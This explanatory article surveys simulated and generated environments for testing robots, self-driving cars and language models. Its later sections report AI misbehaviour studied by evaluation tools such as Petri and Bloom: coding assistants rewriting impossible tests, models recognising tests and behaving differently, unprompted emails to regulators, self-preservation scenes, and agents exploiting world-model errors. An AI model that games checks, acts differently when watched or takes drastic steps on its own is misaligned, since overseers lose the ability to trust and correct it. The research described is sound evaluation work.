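The team left out requests that are dangerous however the robot carries them out, such as pouring bleach onto an electronic device. A separate safety filter can reject those without a simulation. The video tests are for cases where the robot's movements determine whether someone gets hurt or something breaks.

In one video, the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" and a person's hand was near the block. The gripper moved to the block and touched the hand. In another, the instruction was to close a laptop, and the robot did so without first removing a pair of scissors, which could have broken the screen. The team recreated these scenes with real props, and the robot behaved unsafely in the same ways.

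These examples show that generated video can reveal real hazards before anyone gets hurt, but not how reliably it does so. The team doesn't report how many scenes it tested, how often the video showed a hazard that the real robot would have avoided (a false alarm), or how often the video missed a real hazard. Recreating the scenes that looked dangerous can reveal false alarms, but the team would also have to recreate a sample of scenes that looked safe to find missed hazards.

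Suppose the policy would behave unsafely in 50 of 1,000 scenes, and the generated videos show 30 of these hazards along with 20 false alarms. Real tests of the 50 flagged scenes would confirm the 30 hazards but miss the other 20, which are among the 950 scenes that looked safe.

### Whether simulated hazards match real ones

In *ManiGuard*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared real and simulated trials more systematically, though with a hand-built simulator instead of a video model. They tested three policies on a real robot arm and in similar simulated scenes. For each of 12 combinations of policy, task and conditions, they ran 30 attempts on the real arm and 30 in simulation. The tasks included picking objects out of clutter and opening a drawer without knocking over something in its path.

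The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.91 for task success but only 0.09 for the rate of safety violations. With 12 data points, the true correlation for safety violations could still be moderate, and the real scenes only approximately matched the simulated ones. Even so, a simulator that predicts success well may not predict well how often a robot does something dangerous. The same kinds of accident did occur in both settings. For example, one policy knocked over an object before opening the drawer both in simulation and on the real arm. The two recreated Veo examples are evidence of this weaker agreement, in the kinds of accident rather than their rates.

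Peng and colleagues also found that a policy can look safe because it does very little. Before extra training, their policies avoided violations in 78 to 83 per cent of simulated attempts but completed almost no tasks. In at least half of the apparently safe attempts, the robot never touched a relevant object. They therefore also calculated a violation rate that counted only attempts in which the robot touched a relevant object. For one policy, extra training raised the share of attempts with such contact from 41 to 84 per cent and lowered the violation rate in those attempts from 54 to 21 per cent. Multiplying the share by the rate gives an overall violation rate of about 22 per cent before the extra training and 18 per cent after it, so most of the improvement doesn't appear in the overall rate.

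The Veo model's low success rates could hide hazards in a similar way. If a generated gripper fails to pick up a knife, the video can't show what the robot would have done with it.

Ordinary video generation often misses plausible failures that could follow from the given starting images and movements, so *StressDream* (2026) steers a video model toward them. This could also produce more false alarms if the model doesn't reliably distinguish plausible accidents from implausible ones, so real tests would still be necessary.

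Scoring can also miss a hazard. People scored the Veo videos, but the team plans to use a vision-language model so that the tests can run automatically. A judge that works well for ordinary tasks may not be suitable for safety tests. In WorldGym's released code, according to *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), the judge receives only frames 0, 20 and 40 of an attempt. Those frames may be enough to tell whether a carrot ended up on a plate, but they would not show a gripper that touched someone's hand at frame 10 and was clear of it by frame 20.

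## Self-driving cars: generated worlds compared with hand-built simulators

Developers of self-driving cars rely heavily on simulation because the events that matter most are rare and dangerous. According to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, a crash happens about once every 535,000 miles in the US. At that rate, a company would have to record about 54 million miles to capture 100 crashes, and few of them would involve a flooded road. The industry uses hand-built simulators, replayed recordings and world models side by side, so driving is a good field for comparing them.

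One scenario brings out the differences. Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 40 miles an hour (17.9 metres per second) on a flooded road. Another car, doing 25 miles an hour (11.2 metres per second), pulls in 8 metres ahead and holds its speed. To avoid a collision, the self-driving car needs a gap of at least

$$d = \Delta v\, t + \frac{(\Delta v)^2}{2\mu g}$$

where Δv is the difference in speed, t is the delay before the brakes act, μ is the friction between tyres and road, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. With a delay of half a second and a dry-road friction of 0.7, the car needs 6.6 metres and avoids the collision. If water lowers the friction to 0.3, it needs 11 metres and hits the other car. These numbers are invented, but they show that a simulator can get every image right and still give the wrong result. Deep water adds a second danger, because it can carry a car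 away.

### A programmed city

CARLA is a widely used open-source driving simulator that runs on Unreal Engine, a game engine. It comes with free digital streets, buildings and vehicles, and researchers can configure its sensors and weather (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, *CARLA*, 2017). According to *A Survey on Simulators for Testing Self-Driving Cars* (2021), its physics covers wheel friction, suspension and each vehicle's centre of mass.

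CARLA also records exactly what happens, so nobody has to judge from a video whether two cars touched. *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (2017) used one of CARLA's two original towns for training and the other for testing. It lists distance travelled, collisions, and drifting onto the pavement or into the opposite lane among the measurements the simulator reports.

An engineer stages the cut-in by picking a road, setting the weather, lowering the friction and scripting the other car. Researchers at Xiaomi did something similar for *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026). They placed an extra vehicle near the self-driving car and changed that vehicle's behaviour, while keeping the map, weather and background traffic the same. With this kind of control, an engineer can try gaps of 8, 9 and 10 metres and attribute any change in the outcome to the gap.

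Writing scenarios by hand is slow, though. *CARJAN* (2025) describes writing CARLA scenarios as code-intensive and error-prone, and warns that a small scripting mistake can stop the simulator without a clear explanation. Rare events are especially laborious to build because each one may need new objects and new physics. A sofa floating down the street, for example, needs a 3D model of the sofa and simulated water that can move it. The Xiaomi researchers found their simulator data physically consistent but limited to specific traffic situations.

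CARLA can render what a camera would see from any path through its towns. But its streets are artificial, and a policy that brakes correctly there may react differently to glare on water in the real world.

### Replaying a recorded drive

Log replay starts from a real drive instead. *Urban Driver* (2021) describes a simulator that takes a recorded scene and calculates a new path for the self-driving car from the policy's actions. The scene contains the positions of road users and lanes, but no camera images. Those positions are enough to train a planner that works from positions, and the traffic is realistic because people drove that way.

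The recording has to contain the rare event or something close to it. An engineer can take a recorded cut-in and move the other car 5 metres closer, but cannot make a dry road wet. World Engine, from the research group OpenDriveLab, can turn one rare recorded event, such as a cut-in, into many variations. Its behaviour world model generates different ways the road users might have behaved, and another part renders realistic sensor images. The policy then practises on these variations by reinforcement learning.

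Plain replay also can't show how other drivers would have responded. If the policy brakes earlier than the human driver did, the recorded car behind still moves at its recorded speed and may hit the policy's car. Goff, Hogan and colleagues call this the counterfactual problem in *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025).

Policies that work from camera images also need the view from the new path, which no camera recorded. Goff and colleagues, who work for the driver-assistance company comma.ai, first tried to construct it by reprojection. Their program estimates the distance to every point in a recorded image, redraws those points as they would look from the new position, and fills in whatever was hidden. The results are usually good only within about 4 metres of the recorded position. In the cut-in, if the human driver held a steady speed and the policy brakes at 3 metres per second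 squared, the two are 4 metres apart after 1.6 seconds. Reflections are also wrong, because the method accounts for where surfaces are but not for how light behaves on them. This would be a serious fault on a wet road.

The policy can also learn to steer by the smears in reprojected images. The smears get worse as the car moves away from the recorded path, so they show how far it has strayed. They don't exist on a real road, so the policy can't rely on them there.

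### A world model between two pieces of a real drive

Goff and colleagues then replaced reprojection with a world model trained on up to 400,000 one-minute recordings, or about 6,700 hours of driving, at five frames a second. A separate vehicle model turns the policy's steering and acceleration into a new position for the car, allowing for effects such as delayed steering and wind. The world model then generates the view from that position.

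The world model receives two seconds of the past and one second of the real future. The future frames anchor the generated drive, so it has to end where the human driver did. A related network, the plan model, uses the same anchor to predict how a good driver would get there from wherever the policy has put the car. The policy learns to copy that plan, so it practices recovering from its own mistakes, which it could not do by imitating recordings of competent driving.

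Anchoring can hide failures in rare events. In one example, the model turned a traffic light green because the future frames required it. In the flooded cut-in, if the human driver got through safely, the future frames show an undamaged car further down the road. The model would tend to generate a path to that ending even after bad driving. This is useful for teaching recovery but a poor way to find out whether a policy crashes.

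Because the vehicle model is separate, engineers can change its settings without retraining the world model. To simulate a flood, for example, they could lower the tyres' grip and let the world model generate the view. However, the images don't follow the commanded motion perfectly. When the researchers forced the car half a metre sideways in 1,500 generated drives, the video showed it moving less than that on average.

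Policies trained with both methods later drove real cars in comma.ai's driver-assistance system. Goff and colleagues believe theirs was the first policy trained in a world model to be used on real roads. This is evidence that the training carries over to ordinary driving, such as keeping in lane and changing lanes, but it is little evidence about driving in floods.

### The Waymo World Model

Waymo built its World Model to simulate events that its cars had never encountered. By the time Waymo (2026) announced the model in February, its fleet had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver, and billions more in simulation. Most companies train their driving simulators only on their own road data, but Waymo started with Genie 3, which had been trained on a huge and varied collection of videos, and trained it further for driving.

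Engineers can control a simulation in three ways:

- **Driving action.** The car can leave the recorded route. An engineer can check, for example, whether it could safely have gone ahead where it had actually given way.
- **Scene layout.** The engineer can place other road users, alter the road and set the traffic lights.
- **Text.** A prompt can change the weather or the time of day, or describe a whole new scene.

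The model can also start from an ordinary dashcam video and generate what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded there, including lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Waymo says reconstructions made of Gaussian splats, the coloured blobs also used for robot training, break down visually when the new route differs too much from the recorded one, while its World Model stays realistic and consistent.

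The published examples include a tornado, a truck blocking the road and facing the wrong way, a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex, and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. Another shows a friendly elephant, both in camera images and as a lidar point cloud. Generated tasks should be most useful for cases like the elephant, which is new to Waymo's driving policy but hardly new to Genie 3.

The lidar output is less certain than the video. Genie 3 learned from video, and Waymo then trained it to produce lidar data as well. If no Waymo car has scanned an elephant, the model has to infer the laser returns from the animal's shape, which seems manageable for a large solid object. Water is harder because a calm surface reflects much of a laser beam away like a mirror, so a real lidar may receive few or no returns from a flood. Only recordings of real floods could show whether the World Model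 reproduces this effect.

For the cut-in, an engineer could describe the flood in words, place the other car with the layout control and let the policy drive. This would take minutes rather than weeks. But Waymo doesn't explain what determines the car's grip in a generated flood, and the outcome of the cut-in depends on that grip.

So far, Waymo has published only demonstrations of the model. It hasn't compared simulated results with real driving or reported how much a policy improved after training in the generated scenes.

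### Real floods in April and November

About ten weeks after the announcement, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a road with a 40-mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood swept the car away and nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and, as an interim measure, restricted them at times and places where faster roads were more likely to flood.

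The filing doesn't mention simulation, so it isn't evidence that the World Model produced a wrong result, or even that Waymo used it for this situation. The published flood scene was a cul-de-sac, where a car would be moving slowly. Still, the car in April had detected the water. Its mistake was to keep driving, and more realistic images of water would not have corrected that unless the simulation also included a sensible rule about when to stop.

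In November the cars had the opposite problem and stopped on flooded streets. Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026) collects press reports from 18 November. One car stopped in front of water spouting from a manhole and blocked one of the few passable lanes, so other drivers had to go through deeper water to get round it. A passenger elsewhere in the city said their car had pulled over about ten times in an hour and a half. Waymo suspended its service for the rest of the day.

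A simulator that penalised cars only for driving into water would have given the stopped cars full marks. The right action depends on how deep the water is, how fast it is moving and who is behind, and depth is hard to judge from a camera image. A hand-built simulator stores the depth as a number that the scoring program can read, but generated video may have no definite depth.

### Wayve's GAIA-2 and GAIA-3

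The British company Wayve has published more about how engineers control its world models. *GAIA-2* (2025) describes a diffusion model that generates matching video for up to five cameras, in street scenes from the UK, the US and Germany. According to Wayve's *GAIA 2 Technical Report* (2025), the model's inputs include the car's speed and the curvature of its path, the positions of other road users, the weather and the road layout. An engineer could therefore specify the cut-in almost as precisely as in CARLA. But the settings guide what the network generates, whereas in CARLA they determine the outcome through programmed rules.

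GAIA-3 followed in December 2025. James (2025), in *Wayve’s GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation*, reports that it has 15 billion parameters, twice as many as GAIA-2, and that Wayve trained it on ten times as much data. GAIA-3 has three new testing modes. The first generates dangerous variations of a scene, the second shows the same scene through the cameras of a different vehicle, and the third changes the appearance of a scene to check that the policy still works.

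With the second mode, a carmaker that moves a camera from the roof to behind the windscreen doesn't have to record its test drives again.

Wayve says that early studies found GAIA-3's test results close to those of real driving, and that the rejection rate for synthetic tests fell fivefold. James gives no figures for the first claim. The second is hard to assess without the starting rate, because a fivefold fall could mean a drop from 50 to 10 per cent or from 5 to 1 per cent.

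### Do generated worlds rank driving policies correctly?

NVIDIA has tested the same driving policies with camera images from two sources. One was NuRec, which reconstructs recorded streets, and the other was OmniDreams, a world model trained on 21,000 hours of driving. In both sets of tests, a program called AlpaSim tracked the car and the scene, and the traffic, physics and starting positions were the same. Over 501 scenes of 20 seconds each, four policies ranked in the same order by overall incident rate with both image sources.

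The agreement is unlikely to be luck, since four policies can be ranked in 24 orders, but this order may have been easy to get right. Three were versions of one policy with four, two and one cameras, and the driving was likely to get worse with fewer cameras. The fourth, which ranked first, was built from OmniDreams itself. It might have had an advantage in OmniDreams' images, although it also ranked first in NuRec.

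More importantly, the test compares OmniDreams with NuRec, not with real driving. NVIDIA argues that NuRec is a strong stand-in for real driving near the recorded path. But the main attraction of OmniDreams is that it stays realistic far from that path, where NuRec can't serve as a reference. The test therefore supports OmniDreams mostly near the recorded path, where developers need it least.

The comparison also doesn't involve a hand-built simulator such as CARLA. Researchers in robotics have come closer to that by checking video models against the hand-built simulator LIBERO. For cars, NVIDIA's test is the nearest equivalent.

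There is even less evidence about training. *X-World 1.6* (2026) describes a system in which a policy drives through generated camera images and learns from the results. Each run begins with a recorded clip from before the critical event, which gives the policy time to detect the danger and respond. The company's own road testers reported better driving afterwards, but the paper gives no road-test figures. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* also describes training a policy in a world model. It reports results on 1,000 scenes from NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores planned paths rather than driving on the road.

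Stanford HAI's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* concludes that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging a world model in safety-critical use. The UK government is funding DriveSafeSim, in which Wayve and the University of Warwick are trying to validate models such as GAIA-3 for safety evaluation. An earlier framework from the same partners, which a Warwick professor presented to a United Nations body, is instead for testing the datasets behind self-driving cars, as the University of Warwick's *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (2025) explains.

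### Mixed systems, scoring and generated code

Developers can combine the two kinds of simulator, as NVIDIA does. In the flooded cut-in, AlpaSim would track both cars' positions and could detect a collision, while OmniDreams generated the rain and spray. Scoring would then use the positions instead of the images. The friction value would still have to come from a person or a measurement, and the images would have to match the positions. If OmniDreams drew the other car a metre too far away, the policy would brake late for a reason unrelated to its skill.

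Exact positions don't guarantee good scoring either. *TerraTransfer* (2026) points out a fault in the standard score of HUGSim, a driving benchmark, which rates the path the policy plans instead of the path the car takes. In the cut-in, a policy could plan a safe stop at every moment but keep postponing it, and hit the other car even though every plan was safe. The paper introduces a version of the score based on the path the car drives.

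World models also make new scenes easy to produce, but the scenes can still be wrong. When the Xiaomi team generated training data, much of the work moved from building scenes to checking them. The team started from 10,000 recorded clips and combined road types, weather, hazards and other details into prompts for a video generator. It checked the prompts for things like reaction time and braking distance and repaired the ones that failed. People then reviewed the finished videos and removed bad ones.

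A language model could also write the cut-in as a CARLA script. The scenario would then have CARLA's physics and an exact state, much as the levels in Dreaming in Code had Craftax's physics and state. Many of the programs generated in Dreaming in Code failed to run, and automatic repairs would be harder in CARLA because it tends to stop without a clear explanation. The table's evidence on generated code comes from games and business software, so it applies to driving only by analogy.

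| | Hand-built simulator | Neural world model | Generated code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | What people have built; *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* found the data limited in variety | Very wide; Waymo shows floods, a tornado and an elephant | What the engine allows; Dreaming in Code could not add new mechanics to Craftax |
| Cost of a new scene | High; *CARJAN* describes slow, error-prone scripting | A prompt or a video, plus the cost of checking the result | Low per attempt, but about 40% of Dreaming in Code's programs failed |
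| Visual realism | Game graphics in CARLA | Photorealistic, even away from the recorded route in Waymo's examples | That of the engine, or of copied pages in WildAWM |
| Physical accuracy | Explicit friction and suspension in CARLA, accurate only if the settings are | Learned and not guaranteed; the car in Goff and colleagues' video moved less than commanded | That of the engine, plus any mistakes in the code |
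| Repeatability | High; Xiaomi's team changed one car and kept the rest of the scene | Lower; details can drift in long runs, as in Genie 4 | High; WildAWM kept only programs that gave the same result twice |
| Access to the true state | Full, including positions and collisions | None from images alone; NVIDIA adds a program that tracks it | Full, including database records in CrossEnv |
| Scoring | By program, though HUGSim's fault shows that a formula can measure the wrong thing | By a person or a model watching the video, or by program if one tracks the state | By program, but one Dreaming in Code level never checked for the sword it asked for |
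| Duration | No built-in limit; agents played Minecraft for 27 hours | Under ten seconds between anchors for Goff and colleagues, several minutes for NVIDIA | No built-in limit; WildAWM simulates several days of a computer's history |

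## Testing the conduct of language models in simulated situations

Before releasing a language model, developers want to know whether it will deceive people, flatter them or misuse its access to their files. A common method is to have one language model invent a situation and play the users, tools and documents in it, while the model being tested acts. DreamGym imitates a website in a similar way, but to train a model rather than test it. Unlike a driving policy on a generated street, a language model can suspect that it is being tested and may behave differently as a result, so the test may be a poor guide to how the model would behave in real use.

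### Petri: from a seed instruction to a score

In October 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Petri, a tool of this kind. It uses three models: an auditor that runs the scene, a target that is being tested, and a judge that scores the result.

A researcher starts with a seed instruction, a short description of the situation in plain language. In one example from *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026), the auditor must find out whether a coding assistant cheats. The assistant has to fix a real bug in a program that writes HTML tables, but the program's test file also contains a condition that no fix can satisfy. The user asks the assistant to change only the code, not the tests.

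The auditor makes a plan and writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that the target reads before the conversation. It defines tools, such as one for opening files, and sends the first message as the user. By default, none of the files exist, so when the target opens the test file, the auditor writes its contents. When the target runs the tests, the auditor writes the error message. The auditor can return to an earlier point and try another approach, so one audit may have several branches.

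At the end, the judge reads the transcript and scores it for qualities such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). In the example, rewriting the impossible test counts as cheating, and the target should tell the user about the problem instead.

Anthropic first ran Petri on 14 models with 111 seed instructions. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 had the lowest scores for misaligned behaviour, at about 0.15, and the highest scores were about 0.44. But Sonnet 4.5's output often included speculation about whether it was in a test, and Anthropic said this complicated the comparison.

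Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) expanded the set to 181 seeds. Two auditors ran every seed and three judges scored every transcript, so each target received 1,086 sets of scores. The absolute scores mean little, because they depend on how many seeds could provoke a given behaviour. For version 3, Anthropic separated the auditor and target into components that users can adjust independently, and handed development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit.

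A judge can also be wrong about what it reads. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute used Petri to test whether four models would sabotage safety research. The judge flagged a small share of the runs. People read a sample of the flagged runs and found only false alarms, mostly because the target had given a reasonable justification for an imperfect choice.

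### Bloom: many scenarios for one behaviour

Petri is for finding behaviours that researchers may not expect. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, presented a companion tool that measures how often a known behaviour occurs. It starts from a description of the behaviour, with example transcripts if the researcher has any, and works in four stages:

1. **Understanding.** A model works out what the behaviour involves and why it matters.
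2. **Ideation.** A model writes detailed scenarios that might bring it out. For flattery of delusions, for example, a user might believe in a telepathic link with a pet.
3. **Rollout.** A model plays the user and any tools in each scenario while the target responds.
4. **Judgment.** A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for the behaviour, and another model summarises the whole set.

The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of transcripts that score 7 or more. Gupta and colleagues measured it in 16 models for four behaviours: flattery of delusions, instructed sabotage, self-preservation and bias toward the model's own work. They generated three sets of 100 rollouts for each pairing of model and behaviour, or 19,200 in all.

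To check the judge, the researchers scored 40 transcripts by hand. The rank correlation with human scores was 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.1, the judge they chose, and 0.75 for the next best model. With so few transcripts, the true correlation for Opus 4.1 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.74 to 0.93. They had also refined the judge's instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, which probably raised both correlations.

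In a second check, the researchers instructed models to show ten odd traits, such as flattery or growing increasingly peppy, and hid these instructions from the judge. Bloom distinguished the altered model from the ordinary one for every trait except self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often as the altered one.

The rates still depend on how the researcher sets up the tool. The peppy model scored only about 1 point above the ordinary one when GPT-5 simulated the scenes, but about 6 points above it when other models did. Bloom's percentages are therefore useful for comparing models under the same set-up, but they don't estimate how often real users will encounter a behaviour.

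Scenarios with middling average scores also gave the least consistent results when the researchers repeated them. Automatic curricula are designed to find tasks like these, but such tasks add noise to a test, so they need more repetitions.

### How often models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Researchers can count how often the model mentions unprompted that it may be in a test, but this misses any suspicion it doesn't express. They can also ask it directly to tell tests from real use, which probably overstates how much it would notice on its own.

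In Souly and colleagues' scenes, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5 per cent of cases without written reasoning and 36.3 per cent with it. An early version of Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7 and 17.1 per cent. These figures include passing mentions, after which the models often carried on as if the scene were real. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers couldn't read its reasoning.

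In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) directly asked 12 models how test-like transcripts were, using 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They report AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

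Such a score can partly depend on which model wrote the replies in the transcripts. In one comparison, all six models rated real conversations as more realistic when Claude Opus 4.5 had written the replies. A set of real conversations with many Claude replies would therefore make tests seem easier to tell apart from real conversations.

Recognition can distort a result in either direction. As Li and colleagues point out, a model may behave well because it thinks someone is checking, or badly because it thinks nothing in the scene has consequences. A simple model shows the size of the effect. If the target recognises a share q of the tests, the measured rate of bad behaviour is

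$$m = (1-q)\,d + q\,t$$

where d is the rate when it believes the scene is real and t is the rate when it believes the scene is a test. Suppose d is 10 per cent and t is zero. If the target recognises 90 per cent of the tests, the measured rate is 1 per cent. If better scenes reduce recognition to 60 per cent, the measured rate rises to 4 per cent, although the target hasn't changed.

Two such measurements are enough in principle to work out d, but nobody can observe q directly, and belief may not be all-or-nothing. Kissane and colleagues suggest, for example, that a model might change its behaviour only when it is at least 99 per cent sure.

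### What gives a generated scene away

Some clues come from the simulated surroundings. Kissane and colleagues found that when Sonnet 4.5 correctly identified a Petri transcript, it cited overly clean code, odd user behavior, artificial pressure and tool results that contradicted one another. Souly and colleagues also noticed suspiciously convenient tools.

The task itself can also reveal that a situation is simulated. A coding assistant rarely finds evidence of fraud early in its work, so even a perfect imitation of an office would look suspicious if it contained such evidence. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* found that more natural user messages did little to make whole conversations more realistic, because the narrative structure and the harmful subject still made them recognizable as tests.

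To separate the two kinds of clue, Souly and colleagues had their version of Petri, which imitates Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, recreate ordinary tasks from their institute's work. No model could reliably distinguish these recreations from the real sessions, and the best was right 62 per cent of the time. The models still recognised the sabotage scenes as simulated, often because the stakes were high.

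A test that makes a model suspicious may still represent real use quite well, if the model is equally suspicious of dangerous requests in real use. Kissane and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 judged real conversations with harmful requests to be less realistic than ordinary coding sessions, and it sometimes took even the coding sessions for tests.

### Realism filters and real material

Petri 2.0 added a realism filter, a model that checks each of the auditor's moves before the target sees it and sends implausible ones back to be rewritten. Anthropic also rewrote the seeds, for example by adding specific names and background. The filter reduced how often Claude models mentioned a test by a median of 37.2 per cent, the new seeds by 21.7 per cent, and both together by 47.3 per cent.

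As a side effect, several targets took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative. In the transcripts, some appeared to have missed the opportunity, which now came later and among routine material. A lower score can therefore mean that the target overlooked the choice being tested.

Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code to work from. They measured the effect with the realism win rate, which is how often a judge shown one test transcript and one real transcript picks the test as more realistic. A perfect imitation would score about 50 per cent. In scenes like the one with the impossible test, the rate rose from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent. In a scene where the target could prevent its own shutdown, the rate stayed near zero when real material was the only change. Rewriting the seed raised it to 15.0 per cent, and adding real material to the new seed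 raised it only to 19.3 per cent.

Newer models are harder to fool. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried two further methods in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*. In critique refinement, the auditor drafts four versions of each move, and a copy of the target model criticises them. The auditor revises each version twice, and the copy picks the one most like real use. The other method, Dish, runs the target inside the software it would work in, such as Claude Code, so that it gets the real instructions and tools. The table gives realism win rates in per cent, as judged by the target model.

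| Target | All scenes, ordinary Petri | All scenes, critique refinement | Coding scenes, ordinary Petri | Coding scenes, Dish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 26 | 9 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 6 | 0.1 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14 | 23 | 1 | 3 |

Both methods helped, but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 still identified the test more than 90 per cent of the time. The older filter helped even less in the coding scenes, where GPT-5.5 failed to identify the test at most 1 per cent of the time. Critique refinement also made the scenes depart from their seed instructions, especially with GPT-5.5, so it can remove part of the test's purpose along with the clues.

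### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to test a model without inventing most of the situation. The method takes a real conversation with the user's identity removed, deletes the old model's last reply and has a new model write another. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 per cent of these replayed conversations as tests, almost the same as the 5.4 per cent for real ones, but it correctly identified nearly all of the traditional tests.

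Agents that use tools are harder to replay, because files and websites change. OpenAI had another language model imitate the tools. When this model had access to the original run, the code as it was at the time and a database of real tool results, the realism win rate rose from 11.6 to 49.5 per cent. By contrast, when Ahlqvist and colleagues took only the first message from a real session and generated the rest, the best rate for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 stayed below 20 per cent. Most of what the model reads in OpenAI's version is real, which probably explains much of the difference.

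Replay also produces forecasts that developers can check after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, replay correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for prompts that had caused trouble in the past.

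Replay was less successful at forecasting actual rates. Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, its forecasts were no better overall than assuming that the rates had not changed since the previous model. The worst forecast was for using the browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2.

Replay only covers situations that users have already brought to a model, and OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. Few ordinary users give a chatbot the chance to prevent its own shutdown, so researchers still need invented scenarios for such cases.

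### A disposition or a part in a story

Suppose a model in an invented company finds a memo about toxic waste and emails a regulator without being asked. The model may be disposed to act this way, in which case it would do the same in a real company with the same access and evidence. Or it may only be continuing a story. Hidden memos and guilty bosses are familiar from fiction, where the expected ending is that someone exposes the company.

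Anthropic tested this with Petri by changing one element of the scene at a time. Some models tried to report companies even when the "wrongdoing" was plainly harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in sweets, which supports the view that the models were following the plot. But they reported less often when the wrongdoing was less serious, so the harm seems to have mattered too. They also reported much less when the system prompt gave them less freedom to act.

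The story reading isn't entirely reassuring, because a real company's files may happen to resemble the plot, and a model that follows the pattern could then send a false accusation to a real regulator. The two readings differ mainly in when they predict the behaviour will occur.

| Change to the test | If it is a disposition | If it is a part in a story |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the plot but make the wrongdoing harmless | The behaviour mostly stops | It continues |
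| Keep the choice but make the surroundings realistic | It continues | It becomes rarer |
| Look for the same choice in real use | It occurs at a similar rate | It is rare unless events resemble the plot |

The coding scenes come closest to the second test. The realism win rate rose sevenfold while the impossible condition stayed the same, and Sonnet 4.5 still cheated about as often. This suggests that it didn't cheat only because the scene seemed artificial, although the judge could still identify about two-thirds of the realistic versions.

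Ahlqvist and colleagues' results are harder to interpret. GPT-5.5 behaved better in the more realistic scenes, which seems to fit the story reading. But much of its bad behaviour in the original scenes had consisted of drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, when wrongdoing was documented, it had been bluntly ordered to stand down and it had no one to consult. The realistic scenes never combined these conditions, so they didn't test whether GPT-5.5 would still take such steps. Sonnet 4.6 behaved worse in the realistic scenes because it more often went along with harm that was part of routine work. It had refused in the original scenes, where the harm was explicit.

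To separate the readings, researchers would have to change only the realism, keeping the evidence, instructions and available actions fixed, and confirm that the target noticed the choice. Another approach keeps the scene word for word and alters the model's internal signals associated with recognising a test. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which this changed safety-relevant behaviour. These experiments are the most direct evidence that recognition itself affects conduct, but the method requires access to the model's internals and might affect more than the model's belief about the scene.

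## How invalid tasks mislead training and testing, and what catches them

Five main kinds of fault, including unrealistic scenes, can make a generated task invalid. They affect training and testing differently.

| Fault | Example | Effect in training | Effect in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible instruction | A request for a product that no shop sells | Wastes practice, unless a judge wrongly passes an attempt | Makes a capable agent look weak |
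| Wrong dynamics | The imitation of ALFWorld that accepted the command "put" | Teaches actions that fail in the real environment | Pushes the score up or down |
| Drift | A castle that gains a tower while the agent looks away | Changes the task halfway through | Makes the result partly a matter of luck |
| False success signal | A reward model that passes a gripper closed on air | Reinforces failures | Makes a weak agent look capable |
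| Scene unlike anything in use | A coding assistant that finds evidence of fraud early in its work | Teaches habits for situations that never arise | Measures conduct that may not occur in real use |

In training, faults in the agent's favour are the most harmful, because the agent returns to whatever paid and gets better at using it.

A world model's errors can mislead a program that selects for high scores, even if they favour no policy on average. Suppose 100 policies would each score 50 in reality, and the model's errors shift each score at random with a standard deviation of 5. The policy that scores highest in the model will score about 62.5 there, but still 50 in reality. Reinforcement learning tries far more than 100 variations and builds on any error that raises the score.

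### Monsters that never fired

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, trained an agent inside a world model that imitates a scene from the shooting game Doom. The world model was trained on recordings of random play. In the scene, monsters across a room shoot fireballs, and the score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. An average score of 750 counts as solving the game.

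In early experiments, the agent found a way of moving that, in some runs, kept the monsters in the generated game from ever firing. It could also move so that a fireball vanished as it began to form. Neither trick works in the real game. The agent could find such tricks more easily because its input included the world model's internal state, which the model used to generate the next moment of the game.

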